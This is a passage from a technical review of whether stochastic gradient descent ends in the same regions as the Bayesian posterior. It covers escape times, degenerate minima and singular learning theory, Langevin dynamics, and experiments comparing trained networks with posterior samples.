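| Energy (cost of arriving) | 1.6 | 0.5 |

The shallower minimum has the lower energy. At $\eta=0.1$, SGD spends roughly $e^{11}$, or 60,000, times as long there as at the global minimum. Smaller steps increase this ratio, to about 3.6 billion when the learning rate is halved. The Gibbs posterior, by contrast, gives more weight to the deeper minimum at every temperature. With these losses, SGD spends more time at the shallower minimum once the noise variance in the deeper basin is more than 1.25 times that in the shallower one, so a fourfold difference isn't necessary.

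Azizian and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur in higher dimensions too, using a model of the noise suggested by experiments on deep networks. In this model the noise covariance is proportional to the loss times the Hessian. For a minimum with one weight, curvature $h$ and loss $L_i>0$, their bound on the energy of every other region becomes

$$\frac{2}{h\,\sigma^2}\,\log\frac{L_{\text{edge}}}{L_i},$$

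where $\sigma^2$ now stands for the constant of proportionality and $L_{\text{edge}}$ is the lower of the losses at the two ends of a small interval around the minimum. A higher bound makes the other regions less competitive. With $L_{\text{edge}}=1$, reducing $L_i$ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the bound by half, while halving the curvature doubles it. In this model, flatness can count for more than depth.

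The posterior also favours flat minima, but the strength of its preference is very different from SGD's. Suppose two minima have the same loss, curvatures of 1 and 4, and a barrier of height 1 between them. In one dimension, the posterior at low temperature prefers the flatter minimum by the ratio of their widths, which is 2 to 1. If the noise variance equals the curvature in each basin, the effective barriers to leaving are 2 and 0.5, and SGD prefers the flatter minimum by about $e^{1.5/\eta}$, or 3 million to 1 at $\eta=0.1$. Finding that SGD ends in flat regions is therefore weak evidence for the endpoint claim unless SGD also reaches each minimum with the frequency the posterior predicts.

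### The time needed to reach the favoured region

These ratios describe runs long enough to cross the barrier many times. *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) proves matching upper and lower bounds on the expected number of steps to reach the global minimum. To leading order, this number is $e^{E/\eta}$, where $E$ depends on the starting point, the loss and the noise.

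The expected wait is exponential because the number of steps SGD needs to climb a given barrier is proportional to $1/\eta$. On most of these steps the noise has to overcome the gradient, which multiplies the probability of success by some factor below one each time. The probability of the whole climb therefore falls exponentially in $1/\eta$, and the expected wait grows at the same rate.

For the two minima in the table above, the leading-order times are:

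| Learning rate | Steps to leave the deeper minimum | Steps to leave the shallower minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 | 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 150 | 9 million |
| 0.05 | 22,000 | $8\times10^{13}$ |

The right-hand column gives the time to reach the global minimum, which is the time the theorem concerns. The middle column gives the time to reach the region that SGD favours, calculated in the same way. If many runs start at the deeper minimum, most will have moved to the shallower one after a few multiples of the time in the middle column, and the distribution across runs will then be close to stationary. A single run takes far longer to divide its time between the minima in the stationary proportions, because it also has to return to the deeper one.

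Azizian and colleagues tested the prediction on a modified "three-hump camel" function, a standard test problem with two weights and three minima. They started SGD near the middle minimum, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 50, and stopped each run when it came within 0.01 of the global minimum. They did 500 runs at each of several learning rates. The logarithm of the average time to get there rose linearly with $1/\eta$. A line with the slope predicted by the theory had an $R^2$ of 0.97, compared with 0.99 for the best-fitting line.

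The slope depended on a third minimum that doesn't lie between the start and the global minimum. Some runs crossed directly to the global minimum, but others first fell into the third basin, on the far side, which is deeper than the one where they started. Escaping from it takes so long that these runs dominate the average. In general, the exponent depends on the trap that is hardest to escape among those SGD is likely enough to enter, even when there is an easy direct route.

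If every local minimum of the loss is global, the exponent is zero and the expected time grows more slowly than exponentially. Azizian and colleagues point out that this applies to some neural networks. If there are other minima, SGD may not reach the stationary frequencies in practice at small learning rates. Lowering the learning rate to zero during training, as is common, has a similar effect. The limit then depends on the starting point, and in their 2024 paper Azizian and colleagues knew of no results that give its long-run distribution.

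Fast convergence to a global minimum also leaves part of the endpoint claim unproven. In large networks the global minima usually form connected sets, and Huang and Deng cite a proof that in sufficiently overparameterised networks with piecewise-linear activations they all form a single connected set. The energy theorem assigns one probability to each connected set, so in such a network it does not describe how SGD divides its time among the solutions within the set.

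## Degenerate minima: theory and simulated training

Within a connected set of minima, the Gibbs posterior concentrates on the most degenerate points, those with the lowest LLC, as the number of examples grows. Singular learning theory (SLT) proves this for the posterior but has no corresponding theorem for SGD. The energy theorem of Azizian and colleagues makes no prediction within such a set.

### The objection and a reply

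Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, states the objection that there is little reason in advance to expect a local search method such as SGD to prefer degenerate solutions. The posterior favours a degenerate point because many low-loss weights surround it, regardless of how hard they are for training to reach. SGD holds one set of weights at a time and updates it using only the gradients. Gradients are small near a degenerate point, so a large volume of good weights there doesn't by itself pull a run towards it.

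Sceptics can accept that SGD tends to end in broad basins, since some explanations of this don't use SLT, but they doubt a more specific prediction. The loss $L=\tfrac12w_1^2w_2^2$ is zero on both axes, so every point on either axis fits equally well. According to SLT, the posterior concentrates where the axes cross. This applies to training only if something moves SGD along an axis to the crossing.

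One reply is that, at a fixed learning rate and batch size, minibatch noise keeps the loss slightly above its minimum, at a noise floor. Differences in loss much smaller than this gap have little effect on where the weights go, so a direction with a tiny positive curvature behaves like an exactly flat one. For instance, if the curvature is 0.0001, moving a weight from 0 to 4 raises the loss by only 0.0008. On this view, SLT becomes relevant once training reaches the noise floor, even if it never reaches an exact minimum.

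This reply works against the complaint that real networks rarely stop at exactly degenerate points, but it is weaker against the original objection. The noise floor determines which weights are practically equivalent. The posterior also spreads its probability over those weights in proportion to their volume. SGD would have to do the same to match it, and minibatch noise need not spread the weights evenly.

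### Four simulated losses

Corlouer (2024), in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, investigated the question using models with one or two weights. Each model predicts $Q(w)\,x$ for an input $x$, where $Q$ is a polynomial in the weights. The inputs and labels are independent standard Gaussians, so the best prediction is zero and the expected loss is $Q(w)^2$, up to a constant factor and an added constant. Different choices of $Q$ give minima with different degrees of degeneracy.

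| Loss | Simulation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $(w+w_0)^2(w-w_0)^4$ | 10,000 runs of 500 steps, $\eta=0.01$, $B=20$, $w_0=1.8$ | Almost every run left the non-degenerate minimum at $-w_0$ for the degenerate one at $w_0$ |
| $(w+w_0)^4(w-w_0)^6$ | Runs with and without momentum | No run left the less degenerate minimum at $-w_0$ |
| $(w_1^2+w_2^2)^2w_1^2$ | 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps | Runs moved slowly along the line $w_1=0$ towards the origin |
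| $(w_1^2+w_2^2)^2w_1^4$ | 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps, $\eta=0.01$, $B=20$ | Runs stayed spread out along the line $w_1=0$ |

The size of the steps offers a simpler explanation for the result in the top row, which Corlouer reads as consistent with SLT. The curvature at $-w_0$ is $32w_0^4$, or 336 at $w_0=1.8$. Multiplying this by the learning rate, $\eta=0.01$, gives 3.4, and gradient descent is unstable at any minimum where the product exceeds 2, even without noise. The product passes 2 at $w_0=1.58$, close to the threshold of about 1.6 above which the simulated runs escaped. Batch size had little effect on the escape rate, and runs escaped more easily when the barrier was higher, because raising the barrier made the minimum sharper. Both observations suggest instability more than noise carrying runs over a barrier. The post's definition of the minibatch loss includes a factor of one half,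 which would lower the product at $w_0=1.8$ to 1.7, still near the limit.

SGD cannot settle at an unstable minimum, even if a large volume around it gives that region high probability under the Gibbs posterior. The mathematician Engel and coauthors aim to characterise which global minima of an overparameterised model are stable under SGD.

With $(w+w_0)^4(w-w_0)^6$, both minima have zero curvature, so this instability doesn't arise. More runs ended at the more degenerate minimum, $w_0$, but only because its wider basin contained more of the starting points. The posterior eventually concentrates on that minimum, though slowly. With $n$ data points, the low-loss region narrows as $n^{-1/6}$ around $w_0$ and as $n^{-1/4}$ around $-w_0$, so the odds in favour of $w_0$ grow as $n^{1/12}$. A thousand times as much data raises them by a factor of 1.8.

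### How noise moves SGD along a valley

Both two-weight losses have a valley along the line $w_1=0$, where the loss is zero. Near this line and away from the origin, $(w_1^2+w_2^2)^2w_1^2$ behaves like $w_2^4w_1^2$, which is quadratic across the line, and the other loss behaves like $w_2^4w_1^4$, which is quartic. Neither valley has a barrier along it, so barriers cannot explain why SGD moved along the quadratic valley but got stuck in the quartic one.

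The explanation is in the noise. For one example, the gradient of $\tfrac12(y-Qx)^2$ is

$$(Qx^2-xy)\,\nabla Q .$$

On the valley floor $Q=0$, so the average gradient is zero and the gradient noise covariance is $C=\nabla Q\,\nabla Q^\top$, which is also the Hessian of $\tfrac12Q^2$ there. Directions without curvature therefore have no noise. Corlouer's appendix derives that the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian near zero-loss points for models that are linear in their inputs. Corlouer concludes that degenerate directions are "sticky", because the noise cannot push the weights along them.

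That conclusion needs a qualification, since in the quadratic valley the runs did move along a direction with neither curvature nor noise. There $\nabla Q=(w_2^2,0)$ on the floor, so the noise kicks a run sideways. Once it is off the floor, the loss slopes towards the origin as well as back to the line. With the loss $\tfrac12w_1^2w_2^4$, a run at distance $w_1$ from the floor has downhill velocity $-2w_1^2w_2^3$ along the valley. Because $C=A$, the quadratic theory gives $w_1$ a variance of $\eta/(2B)$ at every position along the valley. The average velocity is therefore $-(\eta/B)\,w_2^3$ per $1/\eta$ steps, and after $t$ steps

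$$\frac{1}{w_2(t)^2}=\frac{1}{w_2(0)^2}+\frac{2\eta^2t}{B}.$$

At $\eta=0.01$ and $B=20$, a run that starts at $w_2=1$ reaches 0.98 after 5,000 steps. It takes 300,000 steps to reach 0.5 and another 1.2 million to reach 0.25. The runs in Corlouer's simulation also slowed as they approached the origin and did not reach it.

Similar motion occurs in larger classes of models. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient noise moves the weights systematically along degenerate directions when a model has one of a broad class of continuous symmetries. The law of balance in the previous section describes the same kind of motion. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) establishes a sufficient condition for SGD to be attracted to sets of weights that it cannot leave, including sets that correspond to sparse or low-rank subnetworks.

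So SGD's noise does favor some minima over others, but the LLC doesn't determine which. In the network with weights $u$ and $v$ from the previous section, every point on the curve $uv=1$ has an LLC of 1/2, yet the noise moves SGD along the curve to the balanced point $u=v$, where the curvature $u^2+v^2$ is smallest.

In the quartic valley $\nabla Q$ is zero on the floor, so every example's gradient is zero too. A run that reaches the floor stops there, at any learning rate and any batch size. A run that starts off the floor can only move along $\nabla Q$, because each example's gradient is a multiple of it. To first order in the learning rate, both the average gradient and the noise then carry the run back and forth along a fixed curve, on which

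$$\frac{w_1^2+w_2^2}{w_2^4}$$

keeps its starting value. The curve through $w_1=w_2=1$ meets the floor at $w_2=0.71$. Gradient and noise both fade as a run approaches the floor, so further training hardly changes where it ends. Corlouer tracked the distance of such runs from the origin and found that it stayed constant, even with momentum.

The noise disappears because the model is correct, so the labels contain no pattern that the prediction $Q=0$ misses. When a model is wrong, the gradient noise need not vanish in directions where the loss is flat. Weight decay would also free the stuck runs and take them to the most degenerate point, but only because that point is at the origin in these losses. Corlouer calls the models "very remote" from the high-dimensional losses of neural networks, and points out that training of large language models typically stops before they converge.

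### How strongly the posterior prefers the origin

On the valley floor the loss is zero, so with a flat prior the posterior density is the same at every point of the line. The preference for the origin appears only when the nearby weights are counted, by integrating over $w_1$. In the quadratic valley,

$$\int e^{-n w_2^4w_1^2}\,dw_1=\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{n}}\;\frac{1}{w_2^2},$$

and in the quartic valley,

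$$\int e^{-n w_2^4w_1^4}\,dw_1=\frac{2\,\Gamma(5/4)}{n^{1/4}}\;\frac{1}{|w_2|}.$$

Both formulas hold until $w_2$ is so small that the approximation of the loss fails, which happens near $n^{-1/6}$ in the quadratic valley and $n^{-1/8}$ in the quartic one. At smaller $w_2$, the density levels off.

The integral of $1/w_2^2$ down to the cutoff grows as $n^{1/6}$, so the part near the origin eventually dominates, whereas the integral of $1/|w_2|$ grows only as $\tfrac18\log n$. The table shows the approximate posterior probability that remains far from the origin, at $|w_2|>0.5$, under a uniform prior on $|w_2|\le1$.

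| Examples $n$ | Quadratic valley | Quartic valley |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the prior) | 50% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 15% | 34% |
| 1 million | 6% | 27% |
| 1 trillion | 0.6% | 16% |

The LLC explains this. In the quadratic valley it is 1/2 along the line and 1/3 at the origin, while in the quartic valley it is 1/4 at both. The low-loss volume in the quartic valley scales as $\varepsilon^{1/4}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ around the origin and $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ elsewhere on the line. The post describes the origin as more degenerate in both losses, but in the quartic valley the main SLT formula, $nL+\lambda\log n$, has the same value at the origin as along the line, and only a smaller term, of order $\log\log n$, distinguishes them.

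The quartic simulation is therefore less damaging to the endpoint claim than it looks. If the runs start uniformly over $|w_2|\le1$ on the floor, half of them stay at $|w_2|>0.5$ forever, while the posterior at $n=5{,}000$ puts about a third of its probability there. The gap between SGD and the posterior is larger in the quadratic valley, even though SGD moves in the right direction there. At the same learning rate and batch size, nearly half the runs would still have $|w_2|>0.5$ after 5,000 steps, compared with 15% for the posterior. Corlouer reports that the two distributions also differ in this valley, and conjectures that they would coincide after infinite training.

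### Langevin dynamics along the zero set

If the noise in these simulations were isotropic, runs could move along both valleys. Larsson studies this case for a very general class of losses. The process is

$$dX=-\beta\,\nabla V(X)\,dt+\sqrt2\,dW ,$$

where $V\ge0$ is the loss on a fixed dataset and $W$ is Brownian motion. Larsson assumes that $V$ is real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point, and that the process starts on the zero set, where $V=0$. As $\beta$ grows, the gradient holds the process ever closer to the zero set, and the question is how it moves there.

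The theorem divides the zero set into strata by type of degeneracy, which is given by the LLC $\lambda$ and the multiplicity $m$. The volume of nearby weights with loss below $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $\varepsilon^\lambda(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1}$. One stratum is deeper than another if its $\lambda$ is lower, or if $\lambda$ is equal and $m$ is higher. In the quartic valley, the origin is deeper only because its multiplicity is 2.

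To describe the motion, Larsson uses an energy that determines a reversible process such as this one. For a smooth test function $f$ it is

$$\mathcal E_\beta(f)=\int\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2\,e^{-\beta V}\,dx .$$

Take any stratum, and a function $f$ whose gradient is tangent to the stratum and which is zero near all deeper strata. Then, as $\beta\to\infty$,

$$\beta^{\lambda}(\log\beta)^{1-m}\,\mathcal E_\beta(f)\;\longrightarrow\;\int_{\text{stratum}}\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2\,d\mu ,$$

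where $\mu$ is a measure on the stratum that Larsson derives explicitly. The limiting energy corresponds to a continuous random motion inside the stratum. That motion can leave only by exiting the region under study or by hitting a deeper stratum. This suggests that the process descends through more and more degenerate strata until it reaches the deepest one accessible by a continuous path through the zero set. The starting point can therefore still matter, because a deeper stratum elsewhere may be unreachable.

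A calculation for two weights shows where the pull comes from. Suppose the loss near the valley floor is $L = \tfrac12w_1^2w_2^4$ and the noise is isotropic at temperature $T$. The slope along the valley is $4L/w_2$. The position across the valley, $w_1$, settles quickly, and because the loss is quadratic in $w_1$, its average is $T/2$. The average drift along the valley is therefore $-2T/w_2$. If the loss were quartic across the valley instead, its average would be $T/4$ and the drift would be $-T/w_2$. Applying the same method to SGD, with the noise from Corlouer's model, gives the last column below.

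| Loss near the line $w_1=0$ | Posterior density along the line | Drift with Langevin noise | Drift with SGD noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac12w_1^2w_2^2$ | $1/\lvert w_2\rvert$ | $-T/w_2$ | $-(\eta/2B)\,w_2$ |
| $\tfrac12w_1^2w_2^4$ | $1/w_2^2$ | $-2T/w_2$ | $-(\eta/B)\,w_2^3$ |
| $\tfrac12w_1^4w_2^4$ | $1/\lvert w_2\rvert$ | $-T/w_2$ | $0$ |

Langevin noise has the same strength everywhere, so as the valley gets flatter, the weights fluctuate more widely across it and the pull towards the origin grows without limit. SGD's noise weakens as the curvature falls, so the fluctuations do not widen and the pull fades.

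To compare speeds in the quadratic valley, we choose $T$ so that both kinds of noise spread the weights equally across the valley at $w_2=1$. With $\eta=0.01$ and $B=20$, Langevin dynamics takes an average of 200,000 steps to reach the origin, according to the low-temperature formula. SGD is at $w_2=0.58$ after that many steps and at $w_2=0.22$ after two million.

The top row of the table is the loss with two crossing valleys. SGD approaches the crossing, halving $w_2$ about every 280,000 steps at these settings, which answers the sceptics' specific doubt in this example. In the bottom row, by contrast, training with Langevin noise reaches the origin, while SGD never moves.

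Larsson's theorem covers Langevin dynamics, and SGD only if its noise is isotropic. Larsson notes that the method doesn't immediately extend to noise with covariance equal to the Hessian, which is a case of particular interest and the one Corlouer simulates. The theorem is good evidence about SGLD in the limit of small steps, but it has gaps even there. Larsson proves that the energies converge, which identifies a candidate for the limiting motion, but not that the process converges to it. Larsson also leaves open how to join the motions on separate strata into one. The theorem doesn't cover networks with rectified linear units, because their losses aren't analytic. The strata are also those of the loss on a fixed training set, while most of SLT concerns the population loss.

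### SGD as diffusion through a porous medium

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, make the stronger claim that SGD's local steady state near degenerate minima is a tempered version of the posterior. Their model treats late training as diffusion through a porous medium, with regions of low-loss weights as the pores.

In ordinary Brownian motion the distance travelled grows as $t^{1/2}$. In a porous medium, dead ends and bottlenecks slow the growth to

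$$R(t)\propto t^{1/d_{\text{walk}}},\qquad d_{\text{walk}}>2,$$

which physicists call sub-diffusion. Other researchers have also measured movement slower than Brownian motion late in training. A second quantity, the spectral dimension $d_s$, describes how quickly the process reaches new places: the volume of weights it has visited grows as $t^{d_s/2}$. In open space with $d$ dimensions, $d_s=d$. Obstructions lower it.

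Hennick and De Baerdemacker identify the LLC with the fractal dimension of the medium, since both are exponents of volume. A relation from the physics of disordered materials, the Alexander–Orbach relation, then connects the three exponents:

$$d_{\text{walk}}=\frac{2\lambda}{d_s}.$$

They use it to define an effective diffusion coefficient. A diffusion coefficient is a squared length divided by a time. Covering a distance $\xi$ takes a time proportional to $\xi^{d_{\text{walk}}}$, so

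$$D_\xi=\frac{\xi^2}{\xi^{d_{\text{walk}}}}=\xi^{\,2-2\lambda/d_s}.$$

The length $\xi$ sets how much local detail the model averages over. The theory doesn't supply its value.

They put $D_\xi$ into a Fokker–Planck equation with a fractional time derivative, which depends on the whole history of the density and so produces slow spreading. In a steady state this derivative is zero and the history drops out. Where $D_\xi$ is constant, and with the constant that multiplies the gradient set to one, the solution is

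$$p_s(w)\propto e^{-L(w)/D_\xi}.$$

This is a Gibbs distribution with $n\beta=1/D_\xi$ and a flat prior. Raising it to the power $nD_\xi$ gives $e^{-nL}$, the likelihood in the ordinary posterior. Sub-diffusion changes how long SGD takes to reach the steady state but not the form of that state. The Gibbs form comes entirely from using a single number for the diffusion, which amounts to assuming isotropic noise.

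The argument for that assumption is weak. Hennick and De Baerdemacker take the diffusion matrix to be the Hessian multiplied by $\eta/B$, and prove that it comes arbitrarily close to a multiple of the identity when the learning rate is small or the batch is large. But any fixed matrix does this when multiplied by a small enough number, because the product approaches zero. Multiplying $\mathrm{diag}(1,100)$ by 0.0001 gives a matrix within about 0.01 of zero, yet the noise is still 100 times as strong in one direction as in the other. The shape of the stationary distribution depends on that ratio, as the quadratic case showed. Their starting assumption also implies no noise at all in degenerate directions, the condition that made SGD stick in the quartic valley.

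### The moons experiment

To test the steady state, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units on 512 points from the moons dataset, in which two classes form interleaving half-circles. They trained it from 500 random initialisations with $\eta=0.01$, $B=128$ and 200 passes through the data. After discarding runs that had not converged, they grouped the solutions into clusters and compared how often SGD ended in each cluster with its probability under SGLD. The two disagreed at first, with SGD favouring one cluster. After tempering with $\xi=0.5$ they nearly matched, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009.

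The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the experiment had a free parameter, $\xi$. Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose the value that brought the observed SGD distribution closest to their theory's prediction. With only a few clusters to match, adjusting one parameter can produce much of the agreement, and they did not test the chosen value on a second dataset or network.

The chosen value is also hard to reconcile with their statement that the diffusion coefficient is higher in more degenerate regions, where the LLC is low. With $d_s$ fixed, the formula implies this only for $\xi$ above 1. For example, with $d_s=2$ and $\xi=2$, regions with $\lambda=4$ and $\lambda=8$ have coefficients of 0.25 and 0.016, so the more degenerate region has the higher one. At $\xi=0.5$ the coefficients are 4 and 64, so the less degenerate region has the higher one.

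The posterior side of the comparison came from SGLD chains started from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest LLC. These chains can't show whether the posterior concentrates in regions that SGD never reached, and their starting points may bias them towards low LLC. The paper also assumes that a steady state exists, but 200 passes through 512 points in batches of 128 are only 800 steps. At $\eta=0.01$, the position along directions with curvature below about 0.1 would still depend on where the run started.

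The theory and the experiment also concern different claims. The steady state describes how SGD fluctuates within a region where the LLC is constant, which is the local claim. The experiment counts how many separate runs ended in each cluster, which is the endpoint claim, and a local steady state doesn't determine those counts.

### Exponents in larger models

Hennick and De Baerdemacker also measured how far the weights of larger networks moved. They continued training three language models on TinyStories, a dataset of simple stories, for 1,000 steps. They fine-tuned three image classifiers on Tiny ImageNet, first with the adaptive optimiser Adam and then with 2,000 steps of SGD. They fitted a power law to each model's displacement, with an $r^2$ of 0.98 for the language models and about 1 for the image classifiers.

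| Model | Exponent of displacement | LLC estimate $\lambda$ | Spectral dimension $d_s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | 0.33 | 32 | 21.4 |
| TinyLlama-15M | 0.32 | 76.1 | 48.3 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.49 | 39.3 | 38.7 |
| ResNet18 | 0.004 | 72.05 | 0.57 |
| ResNet34 | 0.004 | 73.5 | 0.62 |
| VGG16 | 0.001 | 159.7 | 0.14 |

Every row satisfies the theory's prediction that $d_s\le\lambda$. But Hennick and De Baerdemacker computed $d_s$ by multiplying the fitted exponent by $2\lambda$, rather than measuring it from the volume that SGD visited. The inequality therefore holds exactly when the exponent is at most 1/2, whatever value is used for $\lambda$, so the LLC does not affect the result. Satisfying the inequality only restates the finding that the movement was no faster than Brownian motion.

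Sub-diffusion can also occur without a porous loss surface. At an ordinary quadratic minimum, the distance from a starting point grows and then levels off, because the curvature confines the weights. A power law fitted across both the growth and the plateau can have an exponent below 1/2. The exponents in the table also vary widely. TinyStories-33M's exponent of 0.49 is barely distinguishable from the 1/2 of Brownian motion. An exponent of 0.004 means that displacement grows by only 3% while the number of steps grows 2,000-fold, so the high $r^2$ for the image models describes a nearly flat curve. If the displacement measured for these models includes the distance covered under Adam, that alone could make the curve flat.

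The LLC estimates are also probably too low if the checkpoints are minima. Each comes from a single SGLD chain of 400 steps with no burn-in, a step size of $\delta=10^{-5}$ and a pull toward the checkpoint of strength $\gamma=100$. With these settings, the chain needs $2/(\delta\gamma)=2{,}000$ steps to equilibrate along nearly flat directions, five times as many as it runs. Underestimating the LLC would lower $d_s$ in the same proportion and leave the fitted exponent unchanged.

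One result avoids the circularity because computing it doesn't require $d_s$ or $\xi$. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST with large batches and low learning rates, the average LLC correlated strongly with the total displacement of the weights. This links the local geometry to how far SGD travels, but it doesn't show that SGD visits weights in proportion to their posterior probability. A direct test of the porous model would be to estimate $d_s$ from the volume of weights visited, fix $\xi$ on one set of runs, and use both to predict the distribution in another.

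## Trained networks compared with samples from the posterior

There is no general theoretical reason to expect the endpoint claim to hold, because the probability that SGD ends in a given basin depends on the gradient noise as well as the loss. However, researchers can test the claim directly by training the same network many times from different random starting weights and comparing the trained networks with samples from the posterior.

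### Functions instead of weights

These tests compare the networks' predictions rather than their weights, because networks with different weights can produce the same outputs. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of 1,024 units therefore has about $10^{2640}$ equivalent orderings, and two training runs practically never end at the same weights. Researchers group together all the weight settings that give the same predictions on a test set and call each group a function. The posterior probability of a function is the total posterior probability of the weight settings in its group.

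Even when SGD and the posterior produce matching functions, they may differ in how they distribute probability among the weight settings that compute the same function. In the network that multiplies its input by $v$ and then $u$, the function depends only on the product of the two weights, but SGD balances them and the posterior doesn't. This difference matters little for predicting a trained network's outputs but a great deal for predicting its LLC.

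### A million training runs

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared two probabilities for each function $f$, given a training set $S$. The first, $P_{\text{SGD}}(f\mid S)$, is how often training produced $f$. They drew random starting weights, trained the network until the first epoch in which it classified all of $S$ correctly, and recorded its labels on the test set. They repeated this between 10,000 and a million times and counted how often each set of labels occurred.

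The second, $P_B(f\mid S)$, is the probability of getting $f$ by drawing weights at random from the prior and keeping only those that classify $S$ perfectly. If $P(f)$ is the prior probability of the function and $P(S)$ is the total prior probability of all functions that fit $S$, then

$$P_B(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

for every function that fits, and zero for the rest. This is the Gibbs posterior for a loss that counts training errors, in the limit $\beta\to\infty$.

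Random weights almost never fit thousands of examples, so Mingard and colleagues approximated $P_B$ with a Gaussian process. The outputs of an infinitely wide network with random weights have a joint Gaussian distribution, whose covariance follows from the architecture. With squared-error loss, they could sample the Gaussian-process posterior directly and use the sign of each output as its label. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, they needed a further approximation, which they consider less accurate.

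All the tasks had two classes and small test sets.

| Task | Network | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, even or odd digits | Fully connected, two hidden layers of 1,024 units | 10,000 | 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST, two groups of clothing | Fully connected and convolutional | 10,000 | 100 |
| IMDb film reviews, positive or negative | Recurrent (LSTM) | 45,000 | 50 |
| Ionosphere measurements | Fully connected, three hidden layers of 256 units | 301 | 50 |

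With 100 test images there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions. In the main MNIST experiment, with a million SGD runs and a million posterior samples, a few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The functions that both methods found accounted for 97.7% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's, and a function's two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. The correlation between the two probabilities was also strong on Fashion-MNIST and somewhat weaker on the other two tasks. On MNIST it became stronger as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 examples.

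These runs stopped as soon as they fitted the data, long before SGD could have approached a stationary distribution. Mingard and colleagues suggest instead that if the regions of weight space corresponding to different functions vary in volume by many orders of magnitude, a run from a random start is likely to reach one of the largest first. They compare this to evolution, where a search often finds common structures before rare ones. On this account, the endpoint claim could hold approximately even if SGD never equilibrates, so the anisotropic noise that makes its stationary distribution differ from the Gibbs posterior might matter less.

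### Differences between optimisers

The functions found by training depend on the minibatch size, which does not appear in the posterior. Mingard and colleagues trained the MNIST network with Adam and the cross-entropy loss.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Standard | 1.13% |
| 128 | Standard | 2.20% |
| 512 | Standard | 2.67% |
| 512 | Four times standard | 2.14% |

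With squared error the trend reversed, and larger batches gave lower test error. The optimiser also affected the distribution over functions. Adam and Adagrad produced similar distributions, as did RMSProp and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably.

The paper calls these differences second-order, which is fair on a scale that covers thirty orders of magnitude. But they are large in terms of error rate, which more than doubles between batch sizes of 32 and 512. The endpoint claim therefore explains why networks generalise at all much better than it predicts which training settings generalise best.

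### What the agreement leaves untested

Agreement on hundreds of functions is weaker evidence than it appears, because the functions are not independent tests. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent and that some images were much harder than others, so a function's probability is roughly a product of one factor per image. If the same images are hard for two methods, the probabilities they assign to the functions will be correlated, even if one method makes more mistakes.

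Suppose that only five test images are ever misclassified, each independently with probability 0.2 by one method and 0.3 by another. The first method gets all five right with probability 0.33 and all five wrong with probability 0.0003. For the second method, these probabilities are 0.17 and 0.0024. Across all 32 functions, the logarithms of the two methods' probabilities are perfectly correlated and no function's probability differs by more than a factor of eight, but the second method makes 50% more errors.

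A small test set also misses any differences on other images, because two networks that agree on its 100 digits count as the same function. Larger test sets quickly become impractical, since doubling the test set roughly squares the number of training runs needed. Mingard and colleagues did find close agreement between trained networks and posterior samples on other small test sets.

The agreement was much weaker with 20% of the MNIST training labels randomised. The average error on 50 test images was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the posterior. The functions that both methods found held 99.3% of the posterior's probability but only 24.3% of the optimiser's, so about three-quarters of the training runs ended at functions that never appeared among the posterior samples. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to a weaker preference for simple functions when labels are noisy, which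 lets the optimiser affect the result more. Their explanation fits the volume argument, but it restricts the endpoint claim to tasks where a few functions dominate.

The Gaussian process also limits the comparison, because in the infinite-width limit used here the covariance between inputs is fixed before training and the hidden layers don't learn new features. The experiment therefore compares finite trained networks with the posterior of an idealised infinite network, not with the posterior of the finite network, which is what SGLD users sample. The neural tangent kernel, a similar idealisation of gradient descent, did worse in the same comparison. It missed functions that accounted for about a third of SGD's probability, and Mingard and colleagues could not explain why.

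Mingard, Rees and colleagues later extended the argument to a wider range of priors in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). They study Boolean function classification and vary how strongly the prior favours simple functions by moving the network between an ordered and a chaotic regime. They report that the prior, combined with an approximate likelihood, accurately predicts the outcomes of SGD training. The 2020 paper had left open whether the match survives a weaker preference for simplicity, and the later work addresses this only for small artificial tasks. The 2020 result still stands for the tasks it covered, but it has not settled the endpoint claim for networks that learn features on realistic data.

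### Fitting the data without gradient descent

With a very small training set, a researcher can sample $P_B$ without a Gaussian process by drawing random weights until some fit the data. The expected number of draws is $1/P(S)$. If a random network were equally likely to produce any labelling, 16 examples with two classes would take about 65,000 draws and 40 examples about a trillion. Real networks produce some labellings more often than others, which can shorten the search, but not enough to make it practical beyond tiny training sets.

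Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, used this guess-and-check method and other gradient-free searches. They found networks that generalised about as well as those trained by SGD, and so concluded that the loss landscape can explain generalisation without a special bias in gradient descent.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, also compared random and SGD-trained networks with zero training error on small samples, but separated the effects of width and depth. Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD but not when sampled at random, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Deeper networks generalised worse under both methods, which suggests that the architecture is responsible.

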